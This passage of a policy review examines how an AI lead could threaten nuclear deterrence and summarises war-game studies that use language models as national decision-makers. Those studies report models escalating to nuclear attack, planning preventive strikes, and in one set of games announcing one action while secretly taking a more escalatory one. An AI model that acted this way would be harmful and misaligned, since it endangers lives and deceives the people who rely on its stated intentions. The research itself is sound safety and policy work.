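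They do disagree about individual cases, above all Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. Allison treats Japan as a rising power that threatened to displace a ruling one. Lebow and Tompkins call this "ludicrous", because Japan's economy was one-eleventh the size of America's. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates put it nearer one-fifth, which is still far behind. This objection does not affect RAND's use of Pearl Harbor to illustrate "Mushroom Cloud Computing", because that example does not require Japan to have been catching up.

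Jack Levy, one of the reviewers in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), takes a position between the two camps. He accepts that many great-power wars happened without a transition and that some transitions passed peacefully, but thinks transitions could still make war much more likely. He also notes that researchers have not settled when war begins during a transition. They usually define the danger zone as starting when the challenger reaches 80 percent of the leader's power. China passed that mark some time ago in GDP adjusted for prices but is far below it in military spending.

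The individual cases are more useful than the totals. In the 1620s the Habsburg general Wallenstein planned a Baltic fleet that he regarded as defensive. According to the Belfer Center, Sweden's king, Gustavus Adolphus, saw it as an attempt to contain his country and invaded Germany in 1630. Lebow and Tompkins find that most of the nine wars that drew in all or nearly all the great powers came from misjudging who would join. In 1914 Austria-Hungary and Germany expected Russia to stay out. Better sensors would not have corrected that mistake, because it was about what other governments would decide, not where their armies were.

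### A naval race with too many sides

The naval treaties between the world wars show how a third power complicates arms limits. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total, but American codebreakers had read its telegrams and knew it would accept 60. The agreement nearly stopped battleship building for a decade, but it did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those instead.

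In 1930 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy met in London to extend naval limits to smaller warships. Italy demanded equality with France. France refused because it also had to protect an Atlantic coast and distant colonies, so equal totals would have left it weaker than Italy in the Mediterranean. Neither country accepted the new limits. Britain therefore could not promise to stay within a fixed total, and the treaty let Britain, the United States and Japan exceed their limits if shipbuilding by a country not bound by them threatened their security.

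What followed was a chain of reactions:

1. In 1929 Germany, which had not signed the 1922 treaty, began building a fast armoured ship with unusually large guns.
2. In 1932 France began a battleship, the *Dunkerque*, that could catch and sink it.
3. In 1934 Italy, whose quarrel was with France, began two much larger battleships.
4. In 1935 France began the *Richelieu* to match the Italian ships.

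Each ship was a reasonable response to one rival but also threatened another. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. An American-Chinese agreement on military AI could have the same problem. If Russia expanded its military AI outside the agreement, the United States would want an exemption, and China would have to treat anything built under that exemption as a threat.

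New targeting software for existing drones would be harder to count than battleships, which each took years to build in a shipyard that foreign diplomats could watch.

### What nuclear weapons and AI change

Both nuclear-age rivalries on Allison's list ended without war, while 12 of the 14 earlier ones led to war. Only the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union is evidence for nuclear deterrence, because the other is the rise of Germany within Europe since 1990, and Germany's supposed rivals, Britain and France, are its allies. The older cases predate nuclear weapons, so they are a poor guide to the chance of war between America and China, and there are too few newer cases to use instead.

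He and colleagues also note that European leaders before 1914 expected a short war and believed that the attacker would win, whereas today's technology generally favours defence and deterrence. Attackers in 1914 did badly, but the belief in attack mattered more than the facts. AI could revive that belief if generals came to think that faster planning and drone swarms would decide a war in days.

AI also changes how much time rivals have to respond. China and Russia were able to spend almost two decades developing their answers to American dominance because their nuclear forces protected them in the meantime. If an AI lead threatened those forces within a year or two, new missiles and submarines would come too late. The calm after 1991 is therefore a reasonable precedent for an American or Chinese lead that grows slowly and leaves rivals able to retaliate, but not for a sudden lead that puts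 their ability to retaliate in doubt.

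## Technical studies of AI and the survival of nuclear forces

To take away a rival's ability to retaliate, a country with an AI lead would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched, stop the order to retaliate from reaching the rival's forces, or shoot down whatever those forces fired. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described these three methods in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In practice, an attacker would probably have to combine them.

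### How the debate began

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. States can put weapons in hardened underground silos, conceal them on submarines or trucks, or own so many that some will survive. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of the article, reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. At those rates, if an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and about 2 in 2017.

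AI had little to do with this improvement, which came from better missile guidance and more precise submarine navigation. AI matters more for concealment, where Lieber and Press had weaker evidence. They compared the great trouble American forces had finding Iraqi mobile missiles in 1991 with the radar satellites, drones and ground sensors available since. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press's article gave no valid technical reason to think American missile submarines were in danger.

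*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) brought AI to the centre of the debate. It reports on three RAND workshops where nuclear specialists and AI researchers considered the years up to 2040. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track and target an opponent's retaliatory forces. Another, which included a prominent expert on software that generates convincing fakes, thought the defender could fool the tracking system. Changes too small for a person to notice in an image can make recognition software mistake one object for another. AI has advanced enormously since 2017, improving both detection and the generation of fakes.

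### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and radio waves almost completely, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it and mixes it with the noise of ships. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed with Lalwani, said that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

To estimate roughly how large the search is, suppose a submarine could be anywhere in 50 million square kilometres of ocean and a sensor can detect it from r kilometres away. Each sensor then covers πr² square kilometres.

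| Detection range | Area per sensor | Sensors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 13 km² | about 4 million |
| 10 km | 314 km² | about 160,000 |
| 50 km | 7,850 km² | about 6,400 |

Software that picked fainter signals out of the noise could therefore make a large difference, since doubling the range cuts the number of sensors needed by three-quarters. Quieter submarines have the opposite effect. The table also makes the attacker's task look easier than it is, because real sensors break down, their detection areas overlap, and the defender can sabotage any in waters it controls.

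Finding a submarine once is also not enough, because at 9 kilometres per hour it could be anywhere in an area of about 250 square kilometres after an hour and about 150,000 square kilometres after a day.

Magnetic sensors detect the disturbance that a submarine's steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, so noise in the water does not affect them. However, the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range takes an instrument eight times as sensitive. Superconductors make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors but need intense cooling. An OpenAI study by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, suggests that if AI discovered superconductors that worked at higher temperatures, navies could deploy many more such detectors. Researchers had not confirmed such a breakthrough when the study appeared.

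Satellites might also help find submarines. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, cites research showing that radar can, in certain conditions, detect the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface. He adds that some lasers can detect submarines down to 200 metres. But water weakens light quickly. In very clear ocean, blue light loses 63 percent of its strength every 40 metres, so a pulse that travels 200 metres down and back keeps about one part in 22,000. In water half as clear, it keeps about one part in 500 million. Pimpale, an AI policy researcher, accepts that satellites would reveal positions only briefly and that underwater drones would have to follow the submarines from there.

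According to Lieber and Press, the United States at times during the Cold War trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Those submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Russian and Chinese submarines now generally operate closer to home, where friendly sensors can help protect them. Defenders can also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. In a chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Fearon relays a suggestion to move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai if they could no longer hide in the oceans. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

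The attacker would have to destroy all the submarines at nearly the same time. If eight were at sea and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, it would have a 66 percent chance of destroying all eight. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying all eight, it would need a success rate of almost 99.9 percent per submarine. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

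### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on large trucks, which can hide under netting or bridges, or in tunnels. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines, because radar works on land and satellites already produce more images than people can examine.

But a launcher can drive away while a weapon is in flight. At 60 kilometres per hour, it travels 10 kilometres in ten minutes and 30 kilometres in half an hour, so the area it could have reached is nine times as large after the longer flight. RAND's model, as Geist and Lohn report it, allows for this movement. With a ten-minute flight, an attacker needs three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to cover one launcher. An attacker firing accurate nuclear cruise missiles from nearby would need only one or two.

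At three warheads per launcher, an attacker would need 300 of the larger warheads to target 100 launchers. If the defender added four convincing decoys for every launcher, the attacker would need 1,500, nearly all that New START allowed the United States to deploy. Better image recognition helps only if it can distinguish decoys from launchers, and it does not solve the problem of flight time. To solve that, the attacker needs weapons that can be redirected in flight or launched from very close to their targets.

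Weapons stationed near mobile launchers might not have to be nuclear, which would make a threat to use them more believable. They would also alarm the defender as soon as they arrived. Geist and Lohn therefore suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a minimum distance from the launchers.

An attack in peacetime would be much easier. In the essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale notes that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations. He estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. A government could guard against this by keeping some launchers on the road at all times, but this would lead to more accidents and more chances for someone to steal or misuse a weapon.

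### Intercepting the survivors

With missile defence, an attacker would not need a perfect first strike, because it could intercept the surviving warheads when they were launched in retaliation. Pimpale gives each of America's 44 interceptors a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance to 96 percent, but the 44 interceptors would then be enough for only 11 warheads, and there would still be a 37 percent chance that at least one got through.

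He thinks AI could make it affordable to put about 100,000 interceptors into space. So many are needed partly because satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a small share are near any launch site at a given moment. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, so overwhelming the defence is cheap. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defence would win.

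Pimpale's evidence on costs supports a smaller reduction. He examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, sales and administration 21 to 22 percent, and production the other 31 to 51 percent. If AI made everything but production free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale thinks this is possible because research and testing account for most of the cost of components. A star tracker, which determines a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

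Fearon expects nuclear states to find ways around any defence. They could add decoys, or build hypersonic missiles and orbital weapons that change course at random. If these failed, the states could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country or send underwater drones into its ports. Such measures might restore deterrence, but they would be harder to control than missiles in silos. A smuggled bomb could be stolen, or found during a crisis.

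### Disrupting nuclear command

An attacker could also try to keep surviving nuclear forces from receiving an order to fire. Fearon proposes separating command networks from other computers and protecting radio messages with both strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He points out that disabling communications usually only delays retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A country can also prepare for the loss of communications. British prime ministers leave sealed instructions on each missile submarine in case it can no longer reach London.

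Warning systems may be easier to disrupt. Pimpale thinks that hackers are unlikely to take them over outright, but that AI skilled at finding software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could help attackers delay warnings or make leaders doubt them. In a ten-minute attack, a few minutes of doubt could leave leaders too little time to respond.

CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) identifies three factors that determine how dangerous a use of AI is: how much of the work humans still do, whether one AI system's failure could bring down everything else, and whether AI favours attackers or defenders. If a country used one program to combine all its satellite and radar data, it might gain time but would also give hackers a single target. Separate systems whose outputs people compare are slower but harder to fool all at once. CNAS recommends that the United States use AI to defend its networks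 and satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that modernising American nuclear command requires urgent attention to governance and resilience as well as new equipment.

Fear of hidden hackers might also restrain an attacker. Fearon observes that commanders who doubt their own networks will be less confident of carrying out any complex operation, and a disarming first strike would be the most complex one ever attempted.

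### Can the defender keep up?

Fearon considers all the routes together and concludes that even superintelligence is unlikely to give a government high confidence in a first strike against well-protected forces. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to work correctly the first time, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. Simulations would not solve this, because nobody could check them against a real case. Edward Geist goes further and argues that AI may help deception more than detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his description of AI as a "fog of war machine".

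These arguments assume that the defender has time to respond. Pruet and colleagues imagine that, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, so that the following decade brings a century of progress. Before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class missile submarines first deploys, sensing would be 50 years ahead of the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life. This is a thought experiment by a company that sells AI, and the study quotes researchers who think AI might slow science down by making flawed theories more useful. Someone would also have to turn the scientific progress into working sensors and place them in the ocean.

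Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could gain the ability to disarm its rivals in two to five years. He accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but expects the leader to develop countermeasures faster. His estimate is qualitative because much of the relevant information is secret. Launching tens of thousands of interceptors without anyone noticing would be difficult, and the defender could send more submarines to sea long before the system was complete.

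*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, takes a position between Fearon's and Pimpale's. It argues that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but that success would be too uncertain to justify the risk. Pimpale replies, in effect, that the leader might not need to attack, because it could reveal its new weapons and demand concessions. This would succeed only if the rival believed the weapons would work, and the rival would have the same reasons as the leader to doubt that.

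### What frightened governments do

A state's beliefs about a weapon can also cause trouble when the weapon does not work. Geist and Lohn argue that a nearly effective tracking system could be more dangerous than one that already works, because neither side would know what it could do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, retired general Jack Shanahan similarly warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. In the model of preventive attack, a state also acts on what it expects to happen.

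Besides dispersing its weapons, a frightened government can plan to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the incoming ones land. Russia seems to have moved in this direction. Around 2000 it planned to rely on mobile launchers and scrap its large silo-based missiles. According to Geist and Lohn, fear that the United States could find the launchers helped change that plan. Russia then developed the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile with several warheads. It would probably not survive an attack without special defences, so Russian leaders would be under pressure to use it early.

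Launching on warning makes false alarms far more dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty correctly judged the report to be an error. If a system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days and the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being real. Even if AI made false alarms 100 times rarer, half of all alarms would still be false. Better warning would be valuable, but it would not make it safe to take people out of the decision.

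Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the more a country fears for its ability to retaliate, the more attractive risky automation of its nuclear forces becomes. A state that expects its submarines to survive an attack can wait for a human decision, but one that expects to lose its leaders and communications in the first minutes may want machines that respond without them. Horowitz and colleagues also think automation might appeal to a regime that fears a coup, since a few loyal people could control the whole nuclear force.

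The Soviet Union came closest to automating retaliation. Late in the Cold War, it feared an American strike on its leadership and reportedly considered a system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", that would launch the surviving missiles if it lost contact with the leaders. The Soviet Union seems to have chosen a version called Perimetr, which passed launch authority to field commanders and kept a human in the process. Russian media say that Perimetr still exists and uses some form of AI.

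Stronger states can be tempted to automate their nuclear response too. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a 2019 suggestion by the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They worried that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave too little time to respond. Several governments, including the American one, have since pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

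Automating retaliation eases the fear of a surprise attack but creates other fears. Geist and Lohn observe that certain and massive retaliation is ideal for deterring a surprise attack but "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when leaders move forces to send signals and a machine could mistake those movements for an attack. A state that is behind in AI would also have particular reason to worry that its rival could hack or deceive the system.

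### Why the size of the arsenal matters

Suppose a first strike destroyed 99 percent of a country's warheads. The warhead counts are SIPRI's rounded estimates for January 2025 and include weapons in storage.

| Country | Warheads | Survivors | Main hidden forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,300 | 43 | Submarines, mobile launchers |
| United States | 3,700 | 37 | Submarines |
| China | 600 | 6 | Mobile launchers, some submarines |
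| France | 290 | 3 | Submarines |
| Britain | 225 | 2 | Submarines |
| India | 180 | 2 | Mobile launchers, a few submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | 2 | Mobile launchers |
| Israel | 90 | 1 | Uncertain |
| North Korea | 50 | 0 or 1 | Mobile launchers |

In reality the losses would be uneven, because submarines at sea would fare much better than bombers at an airfield. But the table shows why the same AI system could disarm a smaller power but leave Russia able to retaliate. An attacker with America's current interceptors would have a fair chance of stopping 6 warheads and almost no chance of stopping 37.

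The United States is in the best position. Its submarines can sail straight into open ocean from two coasts. But it has no mobile launchers, so a breakthrough against submarines would hurt it badly. Russia has more kinds of hidden weapons but no strong AI industry, so Pimpale treats it only as a possible target.

China has the most to gain from a larger arsenal. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected its arsenal to grow from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. The same 99 percent strike would leave 15 of those 1,500 warheads, more than the 11 that today's interceptors could engage if four were fired at each. If American AI improved the strike from 99 to 99.9 percent, only one or two warheads would survive. China could respond by building still more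 warheads or by putting more of them on submarines and trucks.

A small nuclear power may depend on a single hiding place for its weapons. Britain usually has one missile submarine on patrol and the rest in port, so an enemy that found that submarine would have overcome most of the difficulty of destroying Britain's nuclear force. But according to NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, optimists about deterrence argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. Their argument applies to North Korea as well as Britain, unless the attacker thinks it is about to be attacked anyway.

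Geist and Lohn note that the United States wants to track the mobile launchers of minor nuclear powers, and that Russia and China fear the same methods will later work against theirs. If China responds by building more weapons, India has reason to respond to China, and Pakistan to India. After a workshop on American, Russian and Chinese forces, the Center for Global Security Research (2026) concluded that there is no balance all three countries would regard as stable and settled.

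South Asian Voices' *The New Era of Counterforce in South Asia* applies Lieber and Press's argument to India and Pakistan. Both arsenals are small, and missiles can cross the border in minutes, which leaves launchers little time to move. Sensors and software too weak to threaten Russia's forces might still frighten India or Pakistan.

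## War games and experiments with language models

War games are one way to study what a frightened government would choose to do within the limits set by its sensors and missile ranges. Players make decisions for governments in an invented crisis, and the organisers record what they do. Researchers now also use AI language models as players. People bring experience of government and a fear of war that a model may lack, but models can play the same crisis hundreds of times, which officials would not be willing to do.

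### Exercises with human players

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players recommend a response to a crisis while acting as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president. According to Girven, writing for the project team, RAND ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. The two-hour sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

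*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of "Two Moonshots", the scenario closest to a great-power race. Players first learn from US intelligence that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its system has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

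Players often favoured more investment, looser energy regulation, and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how far to go against China. Those who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to respond more aggressively and to bypass the government's usual procedures to act faster. Those who worried more about unsafe AI were willing to give up part of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

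Players who read the same reports therefore gave different advice, depending on what they believed about AGI. This fits Mueller's point that leaders' beliefs matter more than how close AGI really is. The exercise has no Chinese team, so it can show how much risk Americans would accept but not whether a war would follow. Every group also started from the same close race, so the six runs cannot show whether a clear lead for either country would have made the advice calmer or more aggressive.

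"Robot Insurgency" replaces the rival state with rogue AI agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that players in the game's four runs wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan made before a crisis. These measures would help in any world order. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, based on a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in 2025, also urges governments to prepare early.

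In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments, including the United States and China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and was given firmer rules in 2019. Its three lead facilitators drew lessons from 43 games over almost four years. They found that racing tended to destabilise the game world and that cyber operations were a recurring problem. Good outcomes usually required agreements between rivals, but these were difficult to keep.

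An independent party questioned the facilitators systematically, but the lessons still depend on the facilitators' judgement of games they ran themselves. The games also did not test different balances of power. When one team pulls ahead, its lead reflects the choices of all the players, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lead from that of the players.

### Eight nations, one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models make all the decisions in a war game. Eight nations, named after colours and loosely based on real ones, interact for 14 turns of one day each. Some want to change the world order and others to preserve it. On each turn, a nation writes down its private reasoning and chooses up to three actions, not counting messages, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack.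 The prompts say that these actions have real consequences and do not mention a simulation.

All eight nations in a game run on the same model. Rivera and colleagues tested five models from three starting points (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten games for each combination, or 150 in total. They sorted actions into six levels of severity, numbered x = 1 to 6, and scored each action as

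2ˣ − 4

An act of de-escalation therefore scores −2, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60. A nation's score for a turn is the sum over its actions. The results from the calm starting point were:

| Model | Average score | Violent, non-nuclear actions per game | Nuclear attacks per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
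| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 without safety training | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

The score can mislead because it adds up all actions, so many small provocations can outweigh a few attacks. GPT-4 committed no violent acts but scored twice as high as Llama 2. The counts of violent acts are more informative, and they show how much safety training matters. The version of GPT-4 without safety training launched about 20 nuclear attacks per game.

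Every model built up its armed forces, from every starting point, even though nations could disarm and doing so increased their political stability and soft power. In one game, after Purple acquired nuclear weapons, GPT-3.5, playing Red, planned a preventive attack: "a full nuclear attack on Purple to neutralize their nuclear threat".

Divided attention, which Deutsch and Singer expected to slow such races, may not restrain a language model, because the model receives information on all seven rivals every turn. But Rivera and colleagues ran no version with two nations, so nobody can tell from these games whether two nations would have armed faster than eight.

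People reportedly tend to be more cautious than language models in similar war games. Research from before language models existed found that war games that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use. One suggested reason is that the programs left out considerations that are hard to quantify, such as the moral weight of killing.

### What moves a model towards war

Too many things change during a 14-turn game to show why a model attacks. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) uses a simpler design, in which the model reads a short description of a possible military operation and answers with a number from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). Seven factors in the description each take one of two values, which gives 128 combinations, or 640 texts across five scenarios. Chupilkin ran each text 100 times on GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, and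 collected 64,000 answers.

The average answer was 35. It rose by 23 points when the chance of a quick victory went from at most 30 percent to at least 70 percent, and by 26 points with strong domestic support. Heavy civilian deaths, heavy military losses, a severe economic shock and universal condemnation together lowered it by only 29 points.

Of the factors this experiment varied, the chance of victory is the closest to the balance of power. If a lead in military AI improved a country's odds, an adviser like GPT-4o mini would be more likely to recommend war. Better odds had a larger effect when the public supported the war, adding 31 points compared with 15 when it did not.

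Chupilkin then gave four other models one scenario, a sphere-of-influence war resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Each row of the table below the top one shows how many points a factor added or subtracted.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 3 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 33 | 2 | 27 | 39 | 18 |
| Victory likely | +25 | +2 | +4 | −8 | +9 |
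| Strong domestic support | +26 | +1 | +6 | +19 | +13 |
| Heavy military losses | −5 | −1 | −2 | −17 | −6 |
| Universal condemnation | −9 | −2 | −10 | −8 | −7 |
| Opportunity closing soon | −1 | +2 | −1 | +19 | +2 |

The results are only partly consistent, although Chupilkin calls them remarkably consistent. All five models treated domestic support as a reason for war and condemnation as a reason against it. But GPT-4o almost always refused to attack, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was less willing to attack when victory was likely and much more willing when the opportunity was about to close. A state that thinks this way is dangerous when it expects to fall behind, as in models of preventive war.

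Two of the five scenarios resemble a conflict over Taiwan. The average score was lowest, at 30, when the model's country planned to seize an island that it claimed as a province, and highest, at 43, when the country planned to defend such an island. The two scores are not safely comparable, because every text ends with the question of whether to invade Country B, and in the defence scenario Country B is the island that has asked for help. The model probably guessed what was meant, but someone who took the question literally would answer zero. The gap between the scores therefore does not reliably show that AI advisers would strengthen deterrence in the Taiwan Strait.

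### Nuclear crises between frontier models

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) returned to longer games with more capable models, though newer ones have since replaced them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one by each model against a copy of itself. The two invented countries in the games resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

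Each turn has four steps:

1. Each model assesses the crisis, its own judgement and its opponent's honesty.
2. It predicts what the opponent will do next.
3. It announces an intention and secretly chooses an action, which may be different.
4. The game reveals both actions at once and shifts territory towards the side that escalated further.

The models choose among 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. They see descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne gives them, which run from −95 to 1,000. The first use of a nuclear weapon against a target scores 450. At the nuclear levels, there is a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident pushes an action one to three steps higher. Only the country that had the accident knows it was an accident.

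At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened when accidents escalated GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 into all-out attacks. Opponents backed down after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

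Announcements were also a poor guide to later actions. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when it chose a low level of force, but in the middle of the ladder, 70 percent of its actions went further than announced. An opponent that learned to trust Claude early in a crisis was likely to be surprised later.

Games with identical forces could end very differently. In one scenario, allies are watching to see whether each country stands firm:

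| Players | Highest level reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 (threat to destroy cities) | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 (nuclear strike on a homeland base) | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself | 125 (nuclear signalling) | 40 |

Every case involved two powers, so polarity cannot explain the differences. One game per row is little evidence, but it is a reason not to expect a fixed level of danger from a two-power world run with AI advice.

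Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play most. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Luck could explain this reversal, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time if deadlines made no difference. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one, a change that is harder to attribute to luck.

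In one 12-turn game, Claude had nearly won by turn 11. It wrote in its private assessment that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening, because GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage within a year also faces a deadline, so an American or Chinese government with a large AI lead could similarly misjudge a rival that had been cautious only while it still had time.

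The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. One briefing said that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate", and another that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have reacted to this wording as much as to the deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects.

### Did the experiments test the balance of power?

Payne came closest to testing a change in rank. In some games the briefing described Alpha as the rising power and Beta as the declining one, and in others the reverse, while their forces stayed the same. The models reasoned about closing windows of opportunity in all of these games, which Payne counts as strong support for power-transition theory. But the models were partly repeating their briefings, which told the rising power that this was its moment and the declining power that defeat would mean terminal decline.

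Payne also argues that the results challenge the idea that material strength decides outcomes, because GPT-5.2 lost games in which it had the stronger nuclear force. The results do show that a stronger force gives little advantage to a player unwilling to use it. But because the two countries' starting forces did not vary between games, the experiment cannot show how much strength matters in general.

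None of the experiments described here varied the number of great powers or the gap between them. A suitable experiment could always use five countries with 100 units of military power between them:

| Order | Shares of power |
|---|---|
| One dominant power | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Two great powers | 35, 35, 10, 10, 10 |
| Three great powers | 28, 28, 28, 8, 8 |
| Five equal powers | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 |

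Every run would include five countries, which would keep the number of pairs constant, so a difference in results would come from the distribution of power. The researchers would run the first row twice, once with a leader described like the United States and once with one described like China. They would also run every row under two rules, one making retaliation after a nuclear attack certain and the other making it doubtful. They would mainly measure military spending before any crisis, the number of attacks, and whether the leader or a weaker country attacked first.

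Reliably distinguishing a 20 percent chance of war from a 40 percent chance takes about 80 games per setting, so each model would have to play 800 games across the ten settings. A few human groups could play some of the same settings. If people and several unrelated models all became more aggressive in the same settings, the result would be worth taking seriously.

### Why games can mislead

Designers influence the outcome through the rules. In Payne's game, the side that escalates further gains territory, and a side with enough territory wins. Both sides lose forces in a nuclear exchange, but mutual destruction ends the game only if both choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. If only one country chooses it, that country can win outright, and its victim gets no turn to retaliate.

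Deterrence can hardly work in a game without assured retaliation, so the failure of nuclear threats in these games is weak evidence about governments that expect retaliation to destroy their own cities. The models did not have the numerical scores, but they received the results of each turn and could learn from them that escalation was advantageous.

Human players know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder. They may also behave more responsibly than real leaders because colleagues are watching. RAND's players choose among courses of action that their staff present. Their games last two hours, which is too short to reproduce the exhaustion and domestic pressure of a long crisis.

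Another weakness of language models as substitutes for leaders is that their training data includes the theories researchers want to test. If a model reasons like Thomas Schelling, it may be because it was trained on his ideas, so its reasoning is poor evidence that he was right. Rivera and colleagues also suspect that scholars have written more about how states escalate than about how they calm a crisis, and that models pick up this bias.

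Models could also recognize the leaders in Payne's war game, who resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. One is a young, Harvard-educated president with early foreign policy setbacks, and the other is an unpredictable party leader of humble origins. Payne replies that models with identical briefings behaved very differently, and that copying the Cold War would have meant avoiding nuclear use.

The models' readiness to use nuclear weapons might reflect their lack of fear, or Cold War writing that treated small nuclear weapons as usable. Payne also suggests that the human taboo against using them may be weaker than it looks. People have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and no crisis between great powers has yet pushed leaders far enough to use them.

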